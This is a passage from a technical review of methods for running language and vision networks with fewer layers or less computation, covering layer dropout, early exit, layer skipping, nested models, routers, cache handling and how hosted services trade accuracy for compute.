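| 3.9B, layer dropout | 20% | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |
| 8.2B, layer dropout | 25% | 1.663 | 1.991 | 1.777 |

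Layer dropout slightly improved the full 1.8-billion-parameter model and slightly worsened the 3.9-billion one. Its effect on the full 8.2-billion one is unknown because there was no model of that size trained without layer dropout for comparison.

The 1.8-billion-parameter model with dropout had lower loss than the ordinary model, but it scored worse on nine of 11 standard ability tests and equalled it on the other two. At 3.9 billion parameters, the model with dropout had higher loss but scored better on seven of the 11 tests. Most of the score differences are about one percentage point or less, so dropout probably has little effect on the full network's abilities.

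### Early exit and layer skipping

The 3.9-billion-parameter model trained with dropout degraded gracefully when half its layers were skipped. Its perplexity was 8.4, compared with about 630 for the model trained without dropout.

A cut network compares less well with ordinary smaller networks. Half of the 3.9-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.13, slightly above the 2.11 of an ordinary 503-million-parameter model, which needs only about a quarter as much arithmetic. The largest model wasted less computation. After 75% of its layers, its loss was 1.78, between those of the ordinary 1.8-billion and 3.9-billion models, although it was still running the equivalent of about six billion parameters. The main advantage of a cut network is therefore still the memory it saves.

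The depth pattern of dropout determines which kind of cut a network tolerates. Alternating dropout is best for skipping middle layers but does not help early exit. Rising dropout helps early exit and gives a better full network, but it is less effective for skipping. The difference in early exit is probably due to how often each pattern removes the final layers together. Alternating dropout never removes two neighbouring layers at once, so the network never trains without its last ten layers. Rising dropout, in a 40-layer network with a maximum rate of 0.8, removes all of the last ten for about 3% of the texts at the start of training.

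The falling schedule preserved this tolerance, even though it ends training with no omissions. At equal savings in training arithmetic, its early-exit loss matched that of constant schedules and was sometimes lower.

Elhoushi and colleagues also froze some of the finished models and trained extra layers at the exit points to improve the early predictions. Models trained with dropout still had lower early-exit loss, so adding these layers did not make up for training without dropout.

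In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together, so the output is the same as if the full model had worked alone. The draft model can be a subset of the full model's own layers. When drafting this way, an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model ran only 1.02 times as fast as without drafting, while one trained with dropout ran 1.54 times as fast.

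Elhoushi and colleagues did not test which tasks the cut networks could still do. In the healing experiments, loss on web text recovered well but arithmetic did not, so the half-network's loss of 2.13 does not show that it can still solve a math problem or write a valid function call.

### Why ordinary models look robust in some studies and fragile in others

Elhoushi and colleagues report that an ordinary model's loss rises considerably when the model exits just one layer early, and jumps immediately when it skips layers. Yet Lad and colleagues found that language models kept 72–95% of their top predictions after losing almost any layer. The two studies used different measures, cut sizes, layers and models, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

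The choice of measure partly explains this, since loss can rise while the top prediction stays the same. But it cannot be the main reason, because Belrose and colleagues measured loss and found that deleting any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first barely raised it.

The size of the cut matters more. The table compares Elhoushi and colleagues' results for their ordinary model to earlier ones, with the perplexities converted to loss.

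| Ordinary model | Layers removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Garcia) | Best single layer of 36 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Garcia) | Best five of 32 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Kim and colleagues) | Best seven of 32 | about 0.7 |
| 3.9B model (Elhoushi and colleagues) | Last ten of 40 | 2.10 |
| 3.9B model (Elhoushi and colleagues) | Every other layer, 20 of 40 | 4.71 |

Most of the apparent conflict is between studies that removed one layer and studies that removed many. But removing ten of 40 layers (25%) raised the loss three times as much as removing a similar share, seven of 32 (22%). Kim and colleagues searched for layers that the model could spare, while an early exit always removes the last layers, including the final one. Gromov and colleagues had already found that the final layer changes the running total far more than the layers before it.

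Skipping every other layer raised the loss of the ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter model by 2.41 and that of the ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model by 4.71, although the same team trained both with the same recipe. The results don't show why the larger model degraded so much more.

### Suppressing the jump at the final layer

The last layer's unusual role is a product of training. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer turns the running total, using half the cosine distance between the layer's input and output, which they call displacement. In most of the open models they examined, displacement was small in the middle layers and much larger in the final layer. This final-layer jump grew throughout the training of the Pythia and OLMo models. It also appeared in a version of Llama trained to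 make predictions at every layer, so training for early exit does not remove it.

Shibata and colleagues suspected that a network with a large jump relies too much on its last layer and too little on its middle ones. They added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ w(ℓ) · displacement(ℓ)

The weights w(ℓ) add up to 1 and grow exponentially with depth. In the main setting, about 63% of the penalty falls on the last layer and 23% on the one before it. Penalizing the last layer alone only moved the jump back by one layer.

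The experiments used Llama-style models with 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters. In the largest, the penalty reduced the final layer's displacement from 0.076 to 0.002, and most middle layers turned the total slightly more than before. The average score on nine language tests rose from 60.2 to 60.8. This gain is small but probably real, since ten repeated runs of the smallest model improved by an average of 0.41 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance 3.4% of the time. The penalty did not slow training, but it increased the memory needed for the largest model by 36%.

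At all three sizes, the models trained with the penalty had a lower loss at every intermediate exit. This follows almost directly from the method, because if the last layers can barely change the direction of the running total, the prediction must be nearly ready before it reaches them. Shibata and colleagues did not test skipping middle layers. If those layers now contribute more to the prediction, removing them may do more harm, so the penalty could improve early exit but make layer skipping worse.

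### Adjustable networks for images and sensors

Layer dropout is also useful on small devices. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a layer dropout rate that rose with depth. The network has 54 blocks, as did the one in Veit and colleagues' deletion tests. Layer dropout barely helped when those tests removed a single block, but it made a large difference when Korol and colleagues skipped 20. Their network lost only 0.23 percentage points of accuracy, while 20 random deletions had severely damaged the network trained without it.

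Part of that difference comes from choosing the blocks well. Korol and colleagues skipped each block in turn, ranked the blocks by the damage, and then skipped the least important ones together. They also compared the two kinds of training on 500 sets of skipped blocks, and the network trained with layer dropout was much more accurate on average. Even in that network, accuracy differed by almost 50 percentage points between the best and worst sets of 37 skipped blocks. Korol and colleagues ranked the blocks on the same test images that they used to report accuracy, so the results for the chosen sets are probably slightly optimistic.

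On a small circuit board, their program skipped one more block whenever an image arrived while the processor was still busy, and restored blocks when demand fell. With the CIFAR-10 network, it handled 1.97 times as many images as the full network but lost 3.13 points of accuracy. With CIFAR-100, accuracy fell faster as blocks were removed, so the program could use fewer settings and handled only 1.22 times as many images.

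Choosing layers matters even more when a network has several inputs. In *ADMN*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a network that processes images from a colour camera and a depth camera, each with its own 12-layer transformer. They trained both transformers with a dropout rate of 0.2, plus a 10% chance of losing all 12 layers of one camera, and added random noise to the images. A small controller then divided a fixed number of layers between the cameras based on the input. The table shows the results for locating a toy car and recognizing 27 human activities when each camera's image was equally likely to be clean or extremely noisy.

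| Layers run | Location error, controller | Location error, equal split | Activity accuracy, controller | Activity accuracy, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (all) | 21.1 cm | 21.1 cm | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 12 | 21.8 cm | 27.4 cm | 73.1% | 53.1% |
| 8 | 22.5 cm | 78.2 cm | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| 6 | 24.9 cm | 104.0 cm | 64.1% | 7.7% |

Splitting six layers equally across the cameras was barely better than guessing at recognizing activities, even though the network had been trained with layer dropout to handle missing layers. The controller did far better by assigning the layers to the camera that still had a usable picture. This case favours the controller because one camera's picture was often useless. When the noise varied continuously, the controller's error with six layers rose to 53.8 cm, compared with 31.6 cm for the full network. A six-layer network trained from scratch did slightly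 better, at 49.4 cm.

### Nested models

Layer dropout prepares a network for a huge number of possible cuts, most of which it never practises. A nested model prepares for a few chosen sizes. Its training loss is a weighted sum of the losses at each size:

joint loss = c₁ · loss of the smallest network + … + c_g · loss of the full network

All the sizes share weights, so a smaller network is part of the larger one and needs no separate copy of its weights. In 2018, Jiahui Yu and colleagues trained image classifiers that could run with fewer channels, which they called slimmable networks. Batch normalization rescales each channel using averages collected during training. Those averages depend on how many channels run, so Yu's team stored separate averages for each width.

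*MatFormer* (2023) nests smaller versions of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which account for about 60% of its arithmetic, inside the full blocks. Each smaller version uses only the first neurons of the block. For example, if a block has 8,192 neurons, a version with 4,096 uses the first 4,096 rows of the matrix that widens the data and the matching columns of the matrix that narrows it again. Using this version in every layer halves the feed-forward arithmetic and leaves attention unchanged, so total arithmetic falls by about 30%. The first 4,096 neurons learn from the losses of both sizes, while the others learn only from the full network's loss, so they learn to improve on a prediction that the first half can already make alone.

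A two-neuron example shows why ordinary training does not prepare a network to run at reduced size. The neurons add a and b to an output that should equal 10. The ordinary loss, (10 − a − b)², is zero whenever a + b = 10. This includes a = 5 and b = 5, where the first neuron alone gives only 5. The joint loss, (10 − a)² + (10 − a − b)², also penalizes the first neuron's error when it runs alone, so it is zero only when a = 10 and b = 0. This solution is no better at full size, but it still gives 10 when the second neuron is removed.

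In this example the full network loses nothing, because one neuron is enough for the task. When the smaller network cannot do everything, its neurons have to be less specialized, which may prevent the full network from dividing the task among its neurons in a way that would suit it better. Training also takes more computation. In the example above, computing both losses at every step takes 170% of the ordinary arithmetic. Training only one randomly chosen size at each step avoids the extra arithmetic but trains the full network less often.

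A nested network can also use different widths in different layers, which yields many sizes it was not trained at. Google's Gemma 3n uses the MatFormer design, and more recent families, such as LLaMaFlex and Nemotron Elastic (both from 2025), also hold several sizes of language model in one set of weights. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that such methods usually need changes to the architecture, extra parameters or extra losses, none of which layer dropout requires. They did not compare the two approaches experimentally, so it is unclear which gives the better small network for the same training compute.

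### What this implies for ordinary networks

The two 3.9-billion-parameter models have the same design and almost the same loss when all layers run, but skipping every other layer raised the loss by 4.71 in one and 0.38 in the other. How well a residual network tolerates a large cut therefore depends heavily on its training and is hard to predict from the full network's performance.

One explanation, drawn from the toy case, is that many settings of the weights work almost equally well for the full network, and ordinary training does not favor those that also work with parts missing. Networks still develop some tolerance to missing parts as a side effect, but it can differ greatly between two similar models, so an operator has to measure it for each network.

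Training networks to tolerate missing layers raises their loss only slightly, which also suggests that large networks have spare capacity. With the best schedule and 10% less training computation, the increase in loss fell from 0.82% at 271 million parameters to 0.10% at 906 million. If every layer had been working at full capacity, training without some of them should have raised the loss more.

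Networks may be able to gain tolerance to running at reduced size after their original training. Wu and colleagues found that layer dropout had a greater effect during later training on the car-location task than during pretraining. They tested only 12-layer networks on one narrow task, so the result may not carry over to a large language model. If it does, a developer could give an existing network much of this tolerance without retraining it from scratch.

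## Stopping early at run time

Layer dropout and nesting prepare a network to run at reduced size, but they do not determine how much of it to run on a given input. The operator can fix one size for all inputs or use a rule that adjusts the amount of computation for each token as the model generates text. A good rule uses less computation on easy tokens than on hard ones, so it needs a way to tell them apart that takes little computation itself.

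### Thresholds, routers and budgets

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) applied a confidence rule to text generation, stopping at the first layer whose prediction passes a confidence threshold. When summarizing one news article, the model needed all its decoder layers for only a few tokens. Lowering the threshold saves more computation and usually makes the text differ more from the full network's output. This does not always make the text worse. In the same example, the lower of two thresholds produced a summary that scored better against the reference.

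The confidence threshold for stopping early has to suit the model. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) records how confident a shallow layer was about each token and whether its prediction matched the full network's. It uses these records to estimate the chance of a match at each confidence level, then picks the lowest threshold at which that chance is high enough.

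Checking confidence also takes computation. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Turning one hidden state into scores for every token in the vocabulary takes about 525 million multiplications, compared with about 220 million for a whole layer. Checking after each of the first 20 layers would need more arithmetic than running the full network. With a single check at layer 20, a token that passes saves 12 layers and a token that fails adds the work of about 2.4, so the check saves arithmetic only if more than one token in six passes.

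Many systems therefore use a router, a small trained component that reads the token's current state and decides whether to run the next layer. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, tested the simplest kind, a single matrix per layer that produces one score for running and one for skipping. The training loss adds a charge for each layer run:

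total loss = prediction loss + α × number of layers run

A larger α makes the routers skip more.

*Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (2025) introduced FlexiDepth, which adds routers to the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B, along with small adapters that correct the state when a token skips a layer. FlexiDepth skips eight of the 32 layers on average. Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) counted the layers FlexiDepth ran per token on different tasks in *Adaptive Inference in Pre-trained LLMs*.

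| Task | Average layers run |
|---|---|
| Copy a news paragraph | 22.0 |
| Summarize it in one sentence | 28.7 |
| Continue it | 30.3 |
| Repeat a list of numbers | 20.1 |
| Add the numbers | 22.5 |
| Multiply the numbers | 23.9 |

Multiplying numbers took fewer layers than continuing a news story, so the number of layers needed may depend more on how many plausible next words there are than on how hard the task seems.

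Simple routers may not respond to the token at all. On OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer language model, Glavas and colleagues trained the same routers with a constant input in place of the token's state, and the results were equally good. The routers with constant input had learned only how often to skip each layer. Larger routers seem to do better. In *AVERT*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that theirs ran more layers on tokens whose next word was uncertain, and tended to skip layers that would have changed the current prediction less.

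An operator short of compute may want to set the total directly. In Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BUDDY*, the operator gives a budget b, the share of the L layers to run. The first and last layers always run, and a scorer picks the best k of the others, where

k = round(b · L) − 2

With 32 layers and a budget of 75%, the model runs 22 of its 30 middle layers. The scorer chooses which layers to run again for each new token, but the number of layers stays the same.

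Zheng and colleagues apply the budget to the average number of layers run per token over a whole response, so at a budget of 50% one token can run 12 of the 32 layers and another 20. In one response at a 60% budget, tokens ran between 2 and 31 layers, averaging 19.6. Training the same system to keep every token near the budget gave lower ratings at 12 of 13 budgets and an equal rating at the other. This is reasonable evidence that some tokens need more computation than others.

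### A token that stops at layer 20

If a 32-layer model stops after layer 20 on one token, it skips 12 layers, or 37.5% of the total. If it does this for half the tokens in an answer and runs every layer for the rest, the compute budget for the answer is about 81% of the full model's.

The saving exposes later tokens to two kinds of error. The first is a wrong token, on which everything that follows builds.

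The second concerns the cache. Each attention block stores a key and a value for every token, which later tokens use to find and read information about it. Token 50 never reached layers 21 to 32, so those layers have no entry for it. If token 51 is hard and runs all 32 layers, its attention blocks look for entries that do not exist. Engineers have several ways to handle this:

- They can run layers 21 to 32 on token 50 after all, which gives back the saved arithmetic.
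- They can leave the entries out, as Zheng and colleagues do, so that later tokens see a shorter text at those layers. Keeping the entries can improve quality but takes more memory.
- They can fill the gaps with zeros, as Zhou and colleagues do.
- They can compute only the keys and values at each skipped layer, from the state the token had when it stopped. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026), in *vSkipper*, use this method for skipped layers. In Llama-3-8B it takes about 4% of a layer's arithmetic, but the entries are approximate because the state lacks the corrections of the missing layers.

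*River-LLM* (2026) calls the missing cache a critical bottleneck for stopping token by token. It estimates that, with a trained exit layer, such exits could in theory make Llama 3.2 1B up to 3.3 times as fast. Stopping every token of a sequence at the same depth is simpler, but then all of them must run through as many layers as the hardest token needs. If 99 tokens need 20 layers and one needs 30, all 100 run through 30 layers.

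### Drafting with the early layers

Speculative decoding with a model's own early layers also stops early, but only temporarily. *LayerSkip*, a 2024 method, drafts tokens by exiting at an early layer and then uses the remaining layers to check them. Suppose a 32-layer model drafts with its first eight layers:

1. The first eight layers write four tokens, one after another.
2. The other 24 layers process all four positions together, which gives the full network's own choice at each position.
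3. The model keeps the drafts up to the first disagreement, puts the full network's choice there and discards the rest.

A graphics processor with spare capacity can process four positions in about the time it needs for one. If each layer takes one unit of time, each round takes 4 × 8 + 24 = 56 units.

| First wrong draft | Tokens gained | Time with drafting | Time without drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
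| None, or the fourth | 4 | 56 | 128 |
| Third | 3 | 56 | 96 |
| Second | 2 | 56 | 64 |
| First | 1 | 56 | 32 |

If the model always picks its top token, the text is the same as the full network's, because all 32 layers have processed every position that determines a token in the answer. Bad drafts only slow generation, so layer dropout could speed up drafting in Elhoushi and colleagues' test without risking worse answers.

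Drafting therefore doesn't reduce the total arithmetic. Every round in the example takes 4 × 32 = 128 layer runs, the same as writing four tokens normally, and the work on discarded drafts is wasted. The method uses idle capacity to write tokens faster, so it helps little when a service's processors are already full.

### How little newer models can skip without extra training

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei and colleagues asked whether current models suit early exit as they stand. Their adaptability score combines the skip ratio, w = (L − ℓ)/L for an exit after layer ℓ of L, with S, the cosine similarity between the logits at layer ℓ and at the last layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The value of that exit is

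A(ℓ) = S^α · w^(1−α)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to similarity. The model's score is the average of A(ℓ) over every layer except the last. For an exit at layer 20 of 32 with a cosine similarity of 0.6, S is 0.8 and w is 0.375, so with α = 0.5 the value is about 0.55.

The score has a narrow useful range. With α = 0.5 and 32 layers, a model would score 0.67 if its early logits always matched its final ones and 0.47 if the two had zero similarity. The 19 models that Wei and colleagues scored ranged from 0.35 to 0.59.

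The Llama family fits the reported decline over model generations, falling from 0.52 for Llama 2 to 0.44 for Llama 3.3, with a slight recovery to 0.47 for Llama 4. But the Qwen family rose from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3.

In the second test, Wei and colleagues based the exit rule on the final layer's logits. For each token, they ran the full network and took the prediction from the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final ones. They then chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points.

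| Model | MMLU accuracy, full / with exits | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full / with exits | GSM8K layers skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% / 38% | 4.69% | 21% / 17% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 54% / 52% | 0.18% | 37% / 33% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% / 73% | 0.32% | 85% / 82% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% / 24% | 0.00% | 53% / 53% | 0.00% | 0.36 |
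| Qwen3-8B | 41% / 39% | 0.10% | 54% / 51% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% / 69% | 7.26% | 61% / 57% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

The skip columns are percentages of layers, so Llama3-8B skipped about one layer for every 17 tokens on MMLU. Four of the six models could skip less than 1% of their layers on either test. The score did not predict well how much a model could skip, since Qwen3-8B scored almost the same as Llama2-7B but skipped far less.

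The experiment used only 100 prompts per dataset, so a difference of three or four percentage points is three or four questions and could be partly chance. Qwen2-7B's 24% on MMLU is about what guessing would score, so that result shows little. The test also measures the limit of one rule. A rule that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's would never change the text, so any layers it skipped would save compute with no loss of accuracy. On the other hand, Wei and colleagues ran every layer to find the exit points, so their cache stayed complete. A real system would skip layers and leave cache entries missing, which would make its results worse.

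Wei and colleagues found that larger models usually scored higher, perhaps because added layers repeat more work. Ordinary transformers looked better suited to early exit than mixture-of-experts models. State-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens, looked least suited. As Pythia-12B's pretraining went on, its middle layers became less similar to its last one, which fits Shibata and colleagues' finding that the jump at the final layer grows during training. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B reached its final logits at a later layer than the base version did. The type of prompt affected the score less than these factors did.

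GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest score and skipped the most layers. It is one of the newer models, uses a mixture-of-experts design and is post-trained, and all three traits were associated with lower scores in the other comparisons. Its size may help, but Llama4-Scout is larger and scored 0.47.

### Tests where stopping or skipping works better

Classification offers much larger savings. In *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026) classified customer reviews by sentiment, using more layers as they read each additional sentence. For a ten-sentence review and a 32-layer model, the first sentence goes through three layers, then the first and second both go up to layer 6, and so on. A small trained classifier after each layer predicts a category, and the system adds up the classifiers' confidence in each category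 and stops when one total passes a threshold.

With Llama-3.1-8B's weights frozen, exiting at the best fixed layer cut operations by a factor of 3.2 on classifying reviews into two categories, with a loss of two points of accuracy. The two-dimensional method cut them by a factor of 5.8. With five categories, the two-dimensional method could not stay within two points, but exiting at a fixed layer still cut operations by a factor of 2.9. Fine-tuning the whole model narrowed the gap on two categories, to a factor of 4.3 for the two-dimensional method and 3.2 for the fixed layer.

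Hůla and colleagues counted operations but did not measure time. A much smaller network can also be used for this kind of work. In sorting reviews into three categories, ModernBERT Large, a model built for reading text, scored 78%, and the full Llama-3.1-8B scored 80%.

Zhou and colleagues tested their budget method on eight multiple-choice tests of common sense. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3-8B and for ShortGPT, which permanently removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input. Llama-3-8B scores 67.4% with all its layers, and random guessing would score about 35% on average. The speeds are for generating text.

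| Layers skipped, of 32 | BUDDY | ShortGPT | Chance-corrected retention, BUDDY | Speed, BUDDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.4% | 66.7% | 1.00 | 1.01× |
| 8 | 61.2% | 60.2% | 0.81 | 1.19× |
| 12 | 54.4% | 54.4% | 0.59 | 1.30× |
| 16 | 48.1% | 48.0% | 0.40 | 1.64× |

Accuracy falls gradually, as Zhou and colleagues report, but the correction lowers their figure for accuracy retained with half the layers removed from 71% to 40%. Choosing which layers to remove for each input gained about one point at best over always removing the same ones. The main advantage is that one model can run at every compute budget, although all its layers have to stay in memory.

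The 2024 study by Glavas and colleagues gives the most optimistic estimate. They ran OPT-1.3B with all 24 layers and with 12, 8 and 4 evenly spaced layers, then let an oracle pick one of the four answers to each prompt. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence an answer shares with a reference. The oracle's picks matched the full model's average score while using an average of 5.6 layers per token, or 23.3% of the full model's layers.

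Some of that gain must be luck, because the oracle chose using the scores themselves. Even when the budget allowed all 24 layers for every prompt, it chose a version with fewer layers for more than 68% of them, although the four-layer version averaged only 0.249 against 0.342 for the full model. ROUGE-L can also give bad answers high scores. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a model asked for two synonyms wrote "enraged" twice and still scored 0.900.

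### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between skipping layers and exiting early, which Glavas and colleagues compared on the same model. With the same number of layers run, evenly spaced skipping left the final state closest to the full model's, and early exit left it furthest away. But early exit kept the states used for the cache closer to the full model's, since every layer before the exit runs unchanged. Wei and colleagues studied only exits, which always omit the last layer.

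Extra training makes exits more useful. Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded it. On the same score, Llama3-8B got 0.46 and a version trained with the LayerSkip method got 0.54. Hůla and colleagues trained classifiers at every layer. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, the model that stopped five blocks early needed a trained map at its exit.

The task probably matters most, since classification has two advantages that writing a long answer lacks. A classifier gives one answer and stops, so no later token can be affected by its mistake or need its missing cache entries. Hůla and colleagues also found that, before fine-tuning, accuracy usually peaked about halfway through the network and then fell slightly, which fits Lad and colleagues' finding that middle layers are best at distinguishing the meanings of a word.

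LLaMA-3.1-8B degraded sharply in Zheng and colleagues' tests when they cut its compute budget. A second language model rated its answers to everyday instructions from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.65 at a full budget to 3.46 at 75%, 2.89 at 55% and 2.02 at 40%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42.5% at a full budget to 2.0% at 40%. Their reimplementation of BUDDY scored 1.6% on GSM8K at the 40% budget. With every layer running it scored 17.6%, compared with 42.8% for a model fine-tuned on the same data without skipping. Training the network to tolerate skipped layers may therefore have reduced its arithmetic accuracy, though a flaw in the reimplementation could also explain the gap.

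FlexiDepth's results also depend on the test. The paper that introduced it reports no loss on benchmarks. The model card for *FlexiDepth Llama 3 8B Instruct* gives 66.4% on MMLU, against 67.3% for the original model, with 28.3 layers run on average. Da and colleagues found that FlexiDepth lost 3.3 points on GSM8K and 8.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but gained 0.7 on questions about a passage.

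### Skipped layers and saved time

A model that skips layers can still be slower than the original. When Da and colleagues ran FlexiDepth in a standard text-generation program, it skipped a quarter of its layers on average but generated text 21.0% more slowly than the original model with one request and 14.6% more slowly with eight at once. With one request, the routers that decide which layers to skip used up the time saved by skipping. With eight, a layer had to run whenever any of the eight tokens needed it. If each token skips a given layer half the time, independently of the others, all eight skip it together only 0.4% of the time.

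Da and colleagues then built a serving system that separates the tokens that need each layer from those that skip it, and runs the full layer only on the first group. It uses the routers only when the estimated time saved exceeds the time they take to run. When the service was nearly full, the average time to complete a GSM8K request fell by 36.8%, largely because requests spent less time waiting in a queue. The number of requests an overloaded service completed, a better measure of the compute saved, rose by 11.3% on GSM8K and 7.4% on BIG-Bench Hard. Accuracy in the nearly full service was lower than the original model's, at 74.0% against 77.6% on GSM8K and 59.5% against 67.9% on BIG-Bench Hard.

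## What running services cut when compute is short

Da and colleagues built their serving system for research, and there is no public account of a large hosted service skipping layers to cope with demand. On their own pages, operators describe shortening the reasoning, switching to a smaller model, and taking shortcuts in the arithmetic.

Some services may skip layers even though there is no account of it. Drafting with a model's early layers, for example, leaves the text unchanged, so a service could do it without anyone outside noticing. But Da and colleagues measured a slowdown when several requests ran together, which is a practical reason to avoid deeper cuts.

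### A smaller model in reserve

The simplest plan for a shortage is to keep a smaller model ready. Hanafy, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Failure-Resilient ML Inference at the Edge through Graceful Service Degradation* for small sites that run image-recognition models near the cameras they serve. When a server at such a site fails, neighbouring servers rarely have room for full copies of its models. A monitor would detect the failure and switch to backups that are less accurate, slower to respond or limited to fewer images per second.

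Hanafy and colleagues measured models on a Jetson Nano, a small low-power computer, then simulated ten of these computers. They counted an application with no backup as having zero accuracy. Full-sized backups protected up to 10 applications, and smaller backups protected up to 17 with a negligible drop in worst-case accuracy.

Reducing the number of images works through the server's utilization:

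utilization = images arriving per second / images the server can process per second

A server's utilization, the rate at which images arrive divided by the rate at which it can process them, has to stay below 1, or a queue builds up. Suppose a server can process 40 images per second and already receives 24. A second camera sending 24 per second would raise utilization to 1.2, but one sending 10 would raise it to only 0.85. In the simulation, cutting the second camera to 10 images per second also made room for it.

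These are planning figures, and the accuracies come from standard image tests. Hanafy and colleagues warn that less accurate object detection in a self-driving car can threaten lives.

### Gemma 3n and the switch that did not ship

Google released Gemma 3n in June 2025 for phones and other small devices. Its larger version, E4B, keeps about 4 billion parameters in fast memory. Google trained it together with a smaller version, E2B, which is nested inside it, works on its own and keeps about 2 billion parameters in fast memory. Developers can download either one, and E2B runs up to twice as fast (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3n*).

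They can also assemble sizes in between with a method called Mix-n-Match, which sets each feed-forward block to between 8,192 and 16,384 neurons and skips some layers. This is the clearest documented case of a released model that runs with layers left out. Google chose the recommended combinations by testing them on benchmarks such as MMLU, so they may not be the best for arithmetic or function calls.

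Sanseviero and Ballantyne write that Gemma 3n's design makes it possible to switch between E4B and E2B while the model runs, but Google did not include this function, which would matter most in a sudden shortage, in the launched implementations. In mistral.rs, an open program for running models, the user chooses a size when loading the model. Its documentation, *MatFormer and elastic model sizing*, lists about 8 GB of graphics memory for the full 3.98 billion parameters, 5 GB for a 2.49-billion version and 4 GB for E2B. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, a device can also leave out the parameters for sound or images and load them later if it has room.

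Developers pick the size themselves, so a reduction doesn't surprise them. People who use the finished app may never learn which size it runs.

### Shorter reasoning

Current language models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and every token of it needs a pass through the network. Several developers therefore offer "effort" settings that make a model write less. Every layer still runs for each token, so the saving comes from generating fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, states that the setting affects reasoning, answers and calls to software tools.

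The table compares low effort with the highest setting, except in the olympiad row, which compares it with the second-highest. The first two rows come from *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site. The third comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the last from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

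| Model and test | Low effort | Higher effort | Share of cost or tokens kept | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 50 hard coding tasks | 11.5% at $5.35 per task | 30.9% at $19.00 | 28% | 37% |
| Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | about 53% at $0.30 per question | about 61% at $2.23 | 13% | 87% |
| Mythos 5, US mathematical olympiad proofs | 98.3% with 42,000 tokens | 99.8% with 100,000 | 42% | 98% |
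| Fable 5.1, index of many tests | 58 with 13.1 million tokens | 66 with 143.7 million | 9% | 88% |

Cost and token counts measure computation only roughly, but that can't explain such large differences between tasks. The same kind of cut lowered the score on hard coding tasks by almost two-thirds but barely changed it on olympiad proofs. The olympiad result is striking because mathematics is among the first abilities to decline when layers are removed. However, Mythos 5 is far stronger than the models in the layer-removal experiments and had a comfortable margin on this test.

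Low effort can also cause failures that are hard to see. Martin warns that the model may answer from the first search result instead of the third and skip a check it would normally make, so the answer looks finished but rests on partial information. Only one of the 240 olympiad proofs was marked down by more than one judge, and it was a low-effort attempt. That failure was easier to see because the model proved a special case and did not claim a full solution.

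More effort does not always improve results. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from the second-highest effort setting to the maximum cost 46% more and added about half a point, a gain within the noise. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that the score fell at maximum effort on a coding test that counts unrequested changes as errors. In one case, Claude Opus 5 changed a single character at the lowest setting but rewrote the surrounding code at the second-highest.

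An operator also can't treat an effort level as a fixed budget. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", since the model still produces long reasoning on hard problems at low effort. The separate limit on output length is strict, but it can leave an answer incomplete.

### Passing a request to another model

The best public measurements of routing come from a service that routes requests for safety. Classifiers in Claude Fable 5 decline some requests, and Anthropic tells developers in *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* to plan for retrying them on another Claude model. Mythos 5 is the same model without those classifiers, so comparing the two gives an idea of how much the switch reduces performance.

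On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which handed over to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of attempts. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. If the switched attempts had scored at that rate and the rest at Mythos 5's rate, Fable 5 would have reached about 86.9%. The additional loss could be due to chance, to the switched tasks being harder for Opus 4.8, or to the difficulty of taking over half-finished work. The effect of routing also depends on the work. In the Artificial Analysis tests of Fable 5.1, the fallback model wrote only about 4% of the output.

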